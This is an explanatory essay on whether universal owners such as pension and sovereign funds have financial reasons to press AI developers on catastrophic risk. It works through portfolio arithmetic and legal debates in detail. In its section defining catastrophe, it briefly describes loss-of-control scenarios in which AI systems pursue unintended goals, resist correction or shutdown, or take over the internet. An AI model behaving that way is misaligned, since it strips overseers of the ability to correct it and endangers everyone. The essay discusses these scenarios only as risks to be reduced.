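# Universal owners and catastrophic AI risk: whether investors who hold the whole market will press AI developers on safety

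## Who universal owners are and what they are asked to do

A universal owner is an investor whose broad, long-term holdings resemble the whole economy. The usual examples are large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (which invest on behalf of a state). When one company in the portfolio harms others, the owner bears part of the cost because it is invested in those too. Proponents of universal owner theory infer that these investors have a financial reason to make companies do less harm, even at some cost to the company concerned. If they are right, universal owners should want frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to take more care than those companies would take on their own.

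The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which serves schoolteachers in Ontario, Canada, shows what such a portfolio looks like. It has 346,000 working and retired members and held C$279.4 billion in net assets at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its chief executive highlights two new investments from that year: Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, and Donte Group, a dental care company in Spain. The fund's *Q&A with our CIOs* covers another holding, the Australian electricity company Victoria Power Networks. Blarkad's *Ontario Teachers Pension Plan Board* (2026), a summary of the fund's US regulatory filing, lists shares in the bank Capital One. The fund's members therefore have money in an AI developer and in a bank, a power network and a group of dental practices that a misused or uncontrolled AI system could damage. They gain if Anthropic prospers,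 but would lose if an AI system, whether Anthropic's or a rival's, brought down payments or electricity across a region. A 1% fall in the fund's net assets would come to C$2.8 billion.

### Shares, votes and the risk that stays

A share in a company gives its owner a claim on the profits and usually a vote at the shareholder meeting, where owners elect the board of directors and decide on proposals from other shareholders. Ontario Teachers' bought its shares in Anthropic privately, in a funding round in September 2025. Anthropic (2025) announced that investors in that round put in $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, which bought them about 7% of the company in total. The announcement names more than twenty investors, so Ontario Teachers' stake must have been small.

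Investors spread their money over many companies to get rid of the risk that attaches to any one of them. A fraud or a failed product hurts one share price, and across enough holdings such accidents average out. Recessions and wars push nearly all prices the same way and do not average out. Portfolio theory puts the difference in one line. For n equal holdings, each of which moves one-for-one with the market and also has independent ups and downs of its own:

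portfolio variance = market variance + (company-specific variance ÷ n)

Variance here is the square of volatility, the usual measure of how much returns vary. Suppose market volatility is 15% and company-specific volatility is 30%. Then a single share has a volatility of about 34%, a portfolio of 100 shares about 15.3%, and a portfolio of 7,200 shares 15.0%. Diversification removes almost all the company-specific risk but none of the market risk, which is called systematic risk. An investor who owns the whole market cannot reduce this risk by buying other shares, and can only take money out of the stock market or try to make the market itself less risky.

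Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil wealth, owns shares in about 7,200 companies and on average 1.5% of every listed company in the world, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment areas*. At the end of 2025 it held about $22 billion of Meta, which develops AI models, and about $11 billion of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Equibles' *Norges Bank*.

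Ordinary savers can now hold much the same thing through an index fund, which owns every company in a market index in proportion to its size. The philosophical paper *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* traces these funds to work by Harry Markowitz, William Sharpe and Eugene Fama in the 1950s and 1960s. They concluded that a rational investor should hold the whole market, and that trying to pick winning stocks does not pay, because prices already reflect public information. Jack Bogle founded Vanguard in 1975 to sell such funds at scale, and funds that follow the market now hold around a third of equity assets.

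An index fund buys the companies in its index without judging them. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $94 billion, and on December 21 it joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow that index, and market estimates are that they will buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Their managers don't have to think that Anthropic is a sound or safe company. Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, reported that an index rule could keep Anthropic out of the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, for at least 12 months, and funds that follow that index would have to wait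 whatever their managers think of the company.

### Costs that land on somebody else

The theory depends on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a company's activity creates for others and that don't appear in its own accounts. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already an example. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned that attackers are using AI to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, as reported in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Unless a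 court or an insurer shifts the loss, the victim bears it rather than the developer of the AI model. An investor can ignore that loss if they own shares only in the developer, but not if they also own shares in the victim.

Real cases are often less clear-cut, as when outages hit American banks, airlines and Microsoft's services in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank and National Security Agency sources told Congress the outages came from rushed repairs to security flaws that AI models had found. The homeland security secretary was "98 percent" certain that there had been no cyberattack. If that account is right, the banks were harmed by a problem that began with someone else's technology. But they also learned of flaws that criminals might have found first, and better patching might have prevented the outages. It is therefore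 hard to say whether an investor who owned both the banks and the AI company lost overall.

### From saver to company

One or two institutions stand between a saver and the company that might do harm. The saver pays into an asset owner, such as a pension fund. The asset owner either invests the money itself or hires an asset manager, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, which buys the shares and usually casts the votes.

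Ontario Teachers' has a short chain between its beneficiaries and the people who manage their money. The teachers' federation and the provincial government appoint the board, which must act in the interests of all beneficiaries, and the fund's own staff manage about 75% of the assets (Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, *Ontario Teachers' announces positive 2025 results*). Norway's fund has a longer chain at the top. The fund belongs to the Norwegian people, the Ministry of Finance has formal responsibility for it, and Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of the central bank, manages it day to day and votes at every shareholder meeting (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026*, 2026).

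Asset managers hold the votes for most other savers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together hold more than 20% of the average S&P 500 company, almost all of it with other people's money. They use votes, meetings with companies and public statements to influence how companies are run, a practice the industry calls stewardship. Stewardship matters more for index funds than for other investors because an index fund cannot sell its shares in a company over the company's conduct. Much of it happens in private meetings, of which BlackRock held almost 4,000 in 2022 and Vanguard almost 2,000. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* concludes that nobody can measure the effect of these meetings because the firms disclose so little about them. Votes are easier to see. In 2021, for example, a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, placed three new directors on the board of ExxonMobil with the support of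 the three big managers.

Writers disagree about whether those managers are universal owners themselves. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* treats the investor in the index fund as the universal owner and the manager as that investor's representative. The legal article *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* counts the largest index funds as universal owners, though less universal than the biggest pension and sovereign funds. Quigley (2019), in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene*, reserves the term for asset owners and calls the big managers "universal managers", because she thinks their incentives conflict with acting as universal owners. In her view, pension funds end up financing conduct that damages their own long-term interests.

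Quigley's line is more useful for AI. The managers compete on low fees, cannot look closely at every question in thousands of companies, and tend to side with a company's executives when conflict arises. IPE reports a similar complaint from UKSIF, the British sustainable-investment association, that asset managers' standard approaches to stewardship do not commonly address system-wide risks. So the firm that votes a teacher's shares may have little reason to want safer AI, even if the teacher has strong reasons to want it.

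### Where the idea comes from

In the 1930s Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described American companies whose owners had lost control of them to managers. By the 1990s share ownership had become more concentrated again. *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams, 1997) reported that pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions owned over half the equity of the 1,000 largest US corporations. ("Fiduciary" means that these institutions must manage the money for somebody else's benefit.) According to Universal Asset Owners' *Universal Owners*, the corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow concluded from this change that institutions that collectively owned corporate America were responsible for how it was run.

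In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), Hawley and Williams recast that responsibility as self-interest. They argued that diversification had made these institutions "universal owners" with a stake in a broad cross-section of the economy. *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (Hawley, 2011) makes the qualified claim that universal owners' long-term interests coincide with those of the whole economy "to a large degree". Quigley then brought in catastrophic risk, asking how rare but enormous losses affect a portfolio.

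Legal scholars took up the idea in earnest from 2020, when Madison Condon argued that diversified shareholders have reason to curb externalities between the companies they own. Jeffrey Gordon then argued in *Systematic Stewardship* that index funds should focus their influence on risks to the whole market and mostly leave the performance of single companies alone. The risks he listed included climate change and threats to financial and social stability, and AI was added later.

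Some investors have made that addition themselves. Railpen, which looks after more than £34 billion for members of British railway pension schemes, calls itself "a universal owner of assets" in the foreword to *Achieving effective AI governance*, a report it wrote with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. It takes its definition from Quigley, who counts pension funds as universal owners because they face risks that they cannot diversify away. The report lists the rapid development of AI alongside climate change and biodiversity loss as a challenge that calls for "system-wide stewardship".

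Railpen then examines more modest risks. Its diagram of ten AI risks includes cyberattacks, biased decisions and copyright infringement, but not loss of human control. Railpen regards the long-term risks as "virtually unknown", so it concentrates on the short and medium term and promises to keep watch on later developments. The wider field is also young. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) found little attention to what investors could do about AI, and 62 institutional investors from 12 countries took part in its six roundtables to work out some aims and actions.

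### What an AI catastrophe could be

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The term covers events of very different sizes. The smallest are disasters that leave a functioning economy able to recover, such as an attack that shuts down a country's payment system for weeks or a disease engineered with a model's help. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). People might or might not regain control after that. In the worst outcomes, humanity permanently loses control over its future or dies out.

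### The four links

Universal owners can make any of this less likely only if four conditions are all met. For example, an owner needs both a motive and votes to change anything.

1. **The harm must reach the portfolio.** A universal owner has a financial reason to prevent only those losses that lower the value of what it owns. Harm to people that never shows up in company profits gives it no such reason. Extinction raises a stranger problem, since it would leave no market to record the loss.

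2. **Avoiding the harm must be worth more than the gains given up.** Ontario Teachers' bought into Anthropic to pay pensions. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, is staying in after the public listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). And the gains do not stop at the developer's own shares, because cheaper and better AI could raise profits at the bank and the power company as well. Diversified owners have money on both sides of the question.

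3. **The owner must have power over the developer.** Anthropic was the first major AI lab to become a publicly traded company, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported, and that was only in November 2026. Even at a listed company, founders may keep enough votes to overrule everybody else.

4. **The law must allow the owner to use that power.** Directors have duties to their own company, and pension trustees have duties to their members. Competition law adds a further limit, because investors who ask several rival developers to slow down together may be asking for something that looks, to a regulator, like a cartel.

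## How holding the whole market changes what an owner wants from one company

An investor who owns the whole market may want one company to behave differently because it is costing the investor's other companies money or because it is making the whole portfolio riskier. Madison Condon based her argument on the first reason and Jeffrey Gordon based his on the second. Writers often treat the two reasons as one, but they can lead to different conclusions, especially about unlikely but very large disasters.

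### Adding up gains and losses

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, a shortened version of her 2020 article, reasons that an owner whose returns track the whole market should stop one company from harming others whenever the owner's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit. For an AI developer, the owner should back a safety measure if:

share of the developer × cost to the developer < sum, over all other firms, of (share of that firm × harm avoided there)

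Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI developer $20 billion in value and spare other firms $50 billion in losses. An investor who owns 5% of every firm would lose $1 billion on the developer but avoid $2.5 billion in losses on the others. A founder who owns shares only in the developer would just lose money. The investor would therefore favor the measure and the founder would oppose it, even if both cared only about money.

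| Owner | Share of developer | Share of other firms | Loss | Gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large index investor | 5% | 5% | $1bn | $2.5bn | +$1.5bn |
| Small index investor | 0.1% | 0.1% | $20m | $50m | +$30m |
| Fund tilted towards AI | 15% | 5% | $3bn | $2.5bn | −$0.5bn |
| Founder | 20% | 0% | $4bn | $0 | −$4bn |

Whether an owner favours the measure depends on how its stake in the developer compares with its stakes in other firms, not on the size of its holdings. The small index investor favours it just as the large one does, though it has much less reason to spend money campaigning. With these figures, an owner opposes the measure once its percentage stake in the developer is more than 2.5 times its percentage stake in the other firms. The large index investor would also oppose it if less than $20 billion of the $50 billion in avoided harm fell on companies it owns.

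An index fund holds roughly the same percentage of every company, so the developer's weight in the index doesn't affect whether the fund gains from a safety measure with a fixed cost of $20 billion. The weight does matter if the cost grows with the developer's value. If a measure removes 10% of the value of a developer that makes up 1% of the portfolio, the rest of the portfolio has to gain only about 0.1% to make up for it. At a weight of 5% the rest has to gain about 0.5%, and at 20% it has to gain 2.5%. So as AI developers make up more of the market, a universal owner's interests move closer to a founder's.

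### The oil companies

In Condon's example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and each company's share price falls by 20% as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on its holdings in the two companies, which implies a combined stake of about $31.5 billion.

To estimate the benefit, Condon uses DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links emissions to warming and warming to economic damage. She runs it once on current trends and once with 1% of the world's industrial emissions removed each year until 2100. She then adds up the difference in damage over 100 years, discounting it at 7% a year because money later is worth less than money now. BlackRock's portfolio avoids $9.7 billion of damage, which is $3.4 billion more than the intervention costs it.

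That is a fairly thin margin. If other oil producers offset more than about 35% of the emissions cut, the gain would disappear, assuming the avoided damage shrinks in proportion. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock have raised this objection, pointing to state-owned oil companies in particular. Condon calls her example an oversimplification and leaves the effects on supply and demand to a fuller model. The gain also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 7%, a dollar of damage 50 years from now counts for about three cents today.

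Treating BlackRock as the owner is also a problem because it earns only a fee on its clients' money. At 0.1% a year, which *Systematic Stewardship* considers on the high side for an index fund, an extra $3.4 billion in the portfolio would bring BlackRock $3.4 million a year. That might pay for some meetings with oil companies, but it gives BlackRock little reason to confront two of them.

Condon mainly seeks to explain why large investors had begun to press oil companies on climate change. She doesn't conclude that society should want this pressure, and she worries about unaccountable private power. Later writers used her argument to give advice.

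### Paying for a safer market

Gordon starts from the idea that investors care about risk as well as return. Markets reward them only for risk they cannot diversify away, so reducing this risk makes the same return more valuable. *Systematic Stewardship* therefore argues that diversified funds should support measures that lower systematic risk, even if expected returns on part of the portfolio fall.

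On Gordon's reasoning, an owner may be right to support some safety measures that fail Condon's condition. Suppose a measure costs a developer $20 billion and removes a 1% chance of a $1.5 trillion loss to other firms. The expected benefit is $15 billion, which is less than the cost, so the measure fails the condition. An investor who owns 5% of every firm would pay $1 billion for an expected saving of $750 million. The investor might accept this for the same reason people buy house insurance that costs more than its expected payout, which is that a large loss hurts more than many small premiums.

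How much extra to pay depends on how much the owner dislikes risk. Consider a 1% chance of losing half the portfolio, which is an expected loss of 0.5%. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about averages. An owner with a coefficient of 3 would give up a fraction x of the portfolio to remove the danger, where:

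(1 − x)⁻² = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (0.5)⁻² = 1.03

This gives x of about 1.5%, three times the expected loss. So for rare catastrophes, Gordon's argument can justify considerably more caution than Condon's.

It may also pay off sooner. Gordon draws on research suggesting that the fear of rare disasters holds down share prices even in years when nothing goes wrong. If investors came to think a disaster less likely, prices would rise straight away. An owner who makes an AI catastrophe less likely will see this gain only if investors already fear one enough to affect share prices.

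### Why an index fund might manage this

Index funds buy shares without researching the companies, so they are poorly placed to tell a company how to run its business. *Systematic Stewardship* adds that a fund that does improve one company often gains nothing overall, because the improvement hurts a competitor whose shares the fund also holds. In Gordon's example, a better-run Burger King mostly takes customers from McDonald's.

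Diversification doesn't protect against systematic risk, because no other holding makes an offsetting gain when the whole economy is damaged. Fund managers also have some reason of their own to prevent a crash, since it would shrink the assets on which they charge fees. Gordon wants them to press for disclosure across the portfolio, so that markets can price each company's exposure, and to vote on proposals that more specialised shareholders bring forward. He calls this "leading from behind", and he doesn't expect them to become experts on every company.

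The fees may not be a strong enough motive, because a manager who pays for a campaign shares the benefit with every rival fund. Gordon accepts this but thinks managers already spend money on governance policies that also help their rivals. He was once more sceptical. Rose (2024) points out in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship* that in 2014 Gordon and John Armour dismissed the idea that index fund managers could deal with systemic risks by pressing individual companies, because the managers' incentives were too weak.

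The three risks on Gordon's list would reach a portfolio in different ways:

- **Climate change.** He cites an estimate that each degree of warming costs 1.2% of US economic output, and warns that some changes could be sudden and irreversible. No single company's conduct could bring this about.

- **Financial stability.** The S&P 500 fell by 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, and shareholders lost nearly $8 trillion. Here one company can do the damage, as Lehman Brothers did. A fund could side with a bank's management against an activist investor who wants it to take more risk.

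- **Social stability.** This is his most tentative candidate. Diversified investors can tolerate the failure of any one company, so they encourage companies to take risks and cut costs, and employees bear much of the burden. A political backlash could hurt the whole market. A fund might therefore support managers who resist layoffs.

Gosling (2024), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, notes that James Hawley and Jon Lukomnik include AI among the systemic risks that investors should address, together with antimicrobial resistance and mining safety. AI risk resembles banking risk in that one developer could cause enormous harm by itself, for example by losing control of a model, so pressing a single company might be worthwhile. But if the danger lies in a capability that several developers are about to reach, the risk is more like climate change, and one company's restraint may achieve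 as little as one oil company's.

The comparison with banks also shows a problem with index funds waiting for other shareholders to make proposals. Gordon recognises that an activist with a large stake in one bank will probably want it to take more risk. Similarly, an activist with a large stake in one AI developer would probably want it to move faster, so index funds that care about safety might have to make proposals themselves or rely on campaigners with very small holdings.

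### Does the goal pay, and can investors reach it?

Gosling accepts that universal ownership could work in principle but sets two conditions for applying it to a particular problem. Reducing the risk must have a credible, evidence-based route to better risk-adjusted returns for the portfolio, and there must be evidence that investors have the tools to reduce it without exposing their clients to excessive costs. He applies both conditions to asset owners because they set the aims that asset managers carry out.

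His case study is the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, which many investor groups have adopted. He finds good evidence that diversified portfolios would benefit if the world warmed by 2°C or less instead of about 3°C. The benefit of limiting warming further is much less certain. In a model by Rebonato and colleagues, portfolios are worth 27% more at 2°C of warming than at 3.3°C, but only about 4% more at 2°C than at 2.5°C, and the model doesn't cover warming below 2°C. Tighter limits bring costs forward, and investors discount the later damage that those limits avoid. Portfolios are also concentrated in rich countries, where the damage will be smaller.

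Gosling thinks the possibility of a climate disaster can justify a stricter goal, but only if the disaster would be close, fast, severe and bad for company cash flows. The melting of the Greenland ice sheet could raise sea levels by seven metres, but probably over at least 1,000 years, which is too slow to matter to a pension fund's finances. He concludes that the 1.5°C goal does not clearly meet the first condition, though some trustees could decide in good faith that it does.

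An AI catastrophe could meet this part of the test more easily because it might happen within the working lives of a fund's current members, in which case discounting would reduce the present value of the losses less. But a trustee would still need evidence that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify the cost. Gosling could draw on decades of climate economics, and there is no comparable body of research for AI.

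The 1.5°C goal does worse on the second condition. For investors to make a difference, their action has to affect a company, its managers have to change what the company does in response, and other companies must not undo the change. In one set of engagements that Gosling reviews, investors got what they asked for on climate change about 10% of the time. Success rates approached 50% when investors worked together on environmental and social issues, but many requests were for things like disclosure, which cost the company little.

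A more serious problem for the theory is that successful engagements tended to be followed by better returns or lower risk at the company, so investors were mostly asking for changes that were good for it anyway. For universal ownership to work, investors must also be able to secure changes that hurt one company but benefit the rest of their portfolio, and most of this evidence is not about such changes. Gosling still thinks that investors can reasonably pursue more modest climate goals and should spend some of their effort on government policy. Evidence that AI developers respond to investors would be encouraging, but one would have to check whether the developers gave up anything they valued.

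### What owners can ask for and check

Rose agrees that a financially motivated, diversified investor wants to maximise the value of the whole portfolio, which she considers almost true by definition. But she doubts that such an investor would want fund managers to do this by pressing companies to sacrifice their own value. That pressure has to bring in more than it costs and work better than alternatives such as lobbying for better laws.

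Early economic models seemed to show that diversified owners would make companies take account of the harm they do to one another. Rose points out that these models assumed that executives did exactly what owners wanted. Real executives have their own interests, and shareholders control them partly by tying their pay to the company's share price. A fund that loosened this tie to make executives consider the wider portfolio would probably get less careful executives. Paying them according to the portfolio's value would not work either, because one executive has very little influence on it.

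Owners therefore have to make specific demands that they can check. If an owner asks an AI developer to "take catastrophic risk seriously", the developer can agree and carry on as before. A request to delay a model's release until an outside organisation has tested it is easier to enforce, although the owner would still have to judge whether the tests were any good.

Specific demands are the most likely to work but also the riskiest to make. The more clearly a fund asks a company to give up profit for the sake of other companies, the more likely the company's directors are to fear a lawsuit, and the harder it is for the fund manager to deny influencing competitors. In the model by Robert Hansen and John Lott that Rose discusses, a company that gives up profit to benefit its shareholders' other holdings also becomes an attractive takeover target for a buyer who owns little else and can reverse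 the policy.

Rose also doubts that fund managers know enough to act as regulators. They would have to decide how much each company should reduce its harm, which is difficult even for governments. She concludes that diversified investors would not generally want their fund managers to dictate how companies behave. But investors might want managers to force companies to disclose the harm they do, because regulators, customers and campaigners could then act on the information.

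Gordon's work addresses some of these objections. *Systematic Stewardship* argues that asset managers can build the models they need to weigh lower returns against lower risk, and that funds already apply voting policies across all their holdings, knowing that those policies won't suit every company. Gordon has separately replied to Kahan and Rock on the legal risk to directors, and Rose accepts that the size of this risk is debatable. She also accepts that a bonus for meeting a verifiable target could work without weakening executives' other incentives, though she thinks it may be undesirable for other reasons.

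Gordon's answer on modelling is less convincing for AI than for banks or climate change. A fund can look up a bank's capital or an oil company's emissions, which are partial measures of the risk. It is much less clear what a fund should measure at an AI developer, and the developer knows far more about its models than any shareholder does. Gordon and Rose come closest to agreeing on disclosure, which would also help with this problem.

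### The missing numbers for AI

An owner who wanted to repeat Condon's calculation for an AI developer would need several figures that she either had or could assume.

| Input | Condon's oil example | What an owner would need for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the measure | 40% cut in emissions | Cut in the chance of a catastrophe |
| Cost to the company | 20% off the share price | Value lost through delay, testing or restrictions |
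| Harm to other firms | Taken from the DICE model | Loss of company value for each kind of catastrophe |
| Timing | 100 years, discounted at 7% | When a catastrophe might happen |
| Response of competitors | Left out | How much of the danger rivals would recreate |

The cost is probably the easiest to estimate, because a developer can forecast the revenue it would lose from a delay. An owner with shares in several developers should subtract from that loss any revenue that moves to the others. But if customers move to a less careful rival, the safety benefit shrinks too.

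The effect of the measure is the hardest to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe would cost other companies $8 trillion, about as much as shareholders lost in the financial crisis. An owner with equal stakes in every company should then back the $20 billion safety measure if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. If rivals would recreate three quarters of the danger, the measure has to cut the risk from the developer by a full percentage point. Those thresholds are low for anyone who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. But there has been no AI catastrophe of this size to base an estimate on, so two trustees with identical portfolios could disagree in good faith about whether to back the measure.

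## How much of an AI catastrophe shows up in a portfolio

Even an owner who knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe would have a financial reason to prevent only the part of the harm that falls on the companies it owns. Nobody has measured how large that part would be, but *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) measured the equivalent part for climate change and found that index funds bear very little of the damage.

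### The climate damage that index funds bear

Tallarita calculated where the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which together held $1.4 trillion, earn their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but they supplied only 8% of the revenue. He then assumed that companies bear all the climate damage in the countries where they sell, in proportion to their sales. Using the economist Richard Tol's estimates of the damage in each country, he found that the funds bear less than half the damage they would bear if each country's share of their revenue matched its share of world output.

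That result depends heavily on Tol, who places over half of the world's climate damage in India and Africa and only 0.6% in the United States. Another estimate puts the American share at 11%, which would narrow the gap. But Tallarita overstates the funds' losses by assuming that companies bear all the local damage. In poor countries, much of the damage will be deaths, and much of the rest will fall on people whom no index fund invests in, such as the small farmers who grow 90% of Nigeria's rice and wheat.

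Investors also care less about the distant future than most economists think society should. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the economy and can prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. If it discounts the future at 2% a year, a rate most experts accept, it should pay up to about $2.2 billion in 2023 to do so. At 7%, roughly the long-run return on shares, it should pay at most $55 million. With this discounting and the geographic bias combined, index funds would count little more than 1% of the damage.

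Discounting should matter less for AI if a catastrophe could come soon. Even at a 7% annual discount rate, a dollar lost in ten years counts for 51 cents today. The bias towards rich countries may also matter less, since large companies there depend heavily on software and networks. But the owner would still leave out deaths, and losses to people and businesses outside the portfolio.

Tallarita has two further objections, and both would apply even if the funds bore all the damage. The first is that most polluters don't have to listen to the funds. Among the 253 oil, gas and coal companies he examined in a global share index, those in which an insider owns more than 20% make up 61% of the total market value. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, the figure is 94%. These insiders are often governments or families with much of their wealth in the one company, so they have little reason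 to sacrifice its profits for someone else's portfolio. Some AI developers are also controlled by their founders.

Tallarita's other objection is that a single manager runs funds with opposed interests. He simulated how an emissions cut that costs oil companies $1 trillion and benefits all other companies by $1.2 trillion would affect 20 large index funds run by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. State Street's S&P 500 fund gained $2.6 billion, but its energy fund, about a sixteenth of the size, lost $4.2 billion. State Street's funds lost money overall, while BlackRock's and Vanguard's gained. When he assumed that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the funds lost money.

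A manager that offers both a whole-market fund and an AI fund would have the same problem with a safety measure that hurts AI developers. Pension funds mostly avoid this problem because they don't sell funds with competing interests to different customers. They also own bonds, buildings and private companies, so they bear more of the damage than the share funds Tallarita studied. His estimate is probably too low, then, for a universal owner such as Ontario Teachers'.

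### A disaster that the economy survives

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control as separate kinds of catastrophe. The three would look very different to an investor.

Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down payments and electricity across much of the United States for weeks and cost the country $2 trillion. Tallarita cites research that listed companies contributed slightly more than a quarter of American output in 2019. If the damage fell in proportion to output, these companies would lose about $500 billion, and an investor with 1% of each of them would lose $5 billion. The loss could be smaller, because large companies can afford backup systems, or larger, if investors feared another attack and share prices fell further. Either way, the investor would bear a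 much larger fraction of this harm than of climate damage.

An engineered disease would probably show up less in a portfolio than a cyberattack would, because more of the harm would be illness and death. The S&P 500 fell by about a third in early 2020 as Covid-19 spread. It was back at a record high by August, helped by enormous government spending, though most of the deaths were still to come. Quigley (2023) is more hopeful, arguing in *Universal Ownership and the Polycrisis* that the pandemic exposed systemic risks which universal owners have an opportunity to counter at the companies they own.

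### Extinction

A portfolio can't lose more than its full value. If every company collapsed, an owner would lose the same amount whether most people survived or everyone died. So once a disaster is bad enough to wipe out the portfolio, the owner has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets.

The value of listed shares captures only a small part of what would be lost in human extinction. Suppose the world's listed shares are worth $150 trillion and there are 8 billion people. If extinction counts only as the loss of those shares, each life is worth about $19,000. US government agencies have used values above $10 million when deciding how much to spend on preventing a death. Even at $1 million each, 8 billion lives come to $8,000 trillion, and the shares are worth less than 2% of that. Counting people who would have been born later would make the fraction smaller.

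But 2% of an enormous loss can justify a lot of spending. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $150 billion to the world's shareholders, before subtracting any gains from faster AI that they might give up. That is more than seven times the $20 billion spent on the safety measure in the earlier example. If each life is valued at $1 million, the same cut in risk would be worth about $8 trillion to everyone alive.

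Shareholders and society would therefore both favor any measure that achieves this cut for less than $150 billion, which could include a great deal of testing and security work. They would disagree about a measure that costs shareholders $1 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might. Society should support such a measure, but a universal owner that cares only about returns should vote against it.

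### When people lose influence and shares go up

In some AI catastrophes, shareholders might not lose money, at least for a long time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Companies now need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. That reason weakens if AI does most of the work. Any company that keeps people in charge then risks losing to competitors that don't.

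In the milder version of disempowerment, people still have plenty of money but a shrinking share of economic power, while output grows quickly and the economy seems to thrive. In the severe version, people can no longer afford land, energy or even food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable uses. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if nobody intended it.

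An index fund could do very well in the early stages of an AI catastrophe. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a model that AI agents worked out from Chen's specification. In the model's main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total output by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. The model's equations imply that dividends more than triple at AI companies and rise by a fifth at other companies. A fund that owned the whole market would collect 50% more in dividends while the typical household became poorer. Households can't fully protect themselves by buying shares, because they lose wages and can't buy the private stakes that founders and early investors hold.

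The risk of extinction, by contrast, lowers AI share prices in this model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of such an advance. AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends if none of these advances would end in extinction, and at 20.5 times if a fifth of them would. Investors who believed the model would have a financial reason to make extinction less likely, but not to oppose an advance that enriched their companies at the expense of workers.

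Shares would not necessarily keep their value. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so many companies would suffer if households ran out of money, unless AI systems and the businesses they run became customers instead. Shareholders also rely on courts and governments to enforce their claims, and a society that no longer needs people might stop paying them dividends. A far-sighted owner might worry about this, but if the losses come 40 years after the gains, a 7% discount rate reduces each dollar lost to about seven cents.

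*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that infrastructure and markets could become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk economic collapse. A universal owner that had failed to object earlier would then have a financial reason to oppose attempts to restore human control.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, is less pessimistic, arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will keep their influence, since a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. The article may be right, but that wouldn't support universal owner theory. Governments would probably pay for redistribution by taxing the profits that universal owners collect, which would give these owners a financial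 reason to resist it.

### Planning for the worst losses

Quigley reaches the opposite conclusion from Tallarita and asks universal owners to focus on "fat-tail" events, which are extreme losses that are rare but much more common than a bell curve implies.

The mathematics of risk aversion can support her. For the owner in the earlier example, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, the amount worth paying rises very quickly as the possible loss approaches 100%:

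| Share of portfolio lost | Expected loss, at a 1% chance | Most the owner would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 29% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 90% |

The expected loss roughly doubles from the top row to the bottom, but the payment rises about sixtyfold. On this view, a long-term owner should focus most of its planning on the very worst cases, even though its losses can't exceed 100%.

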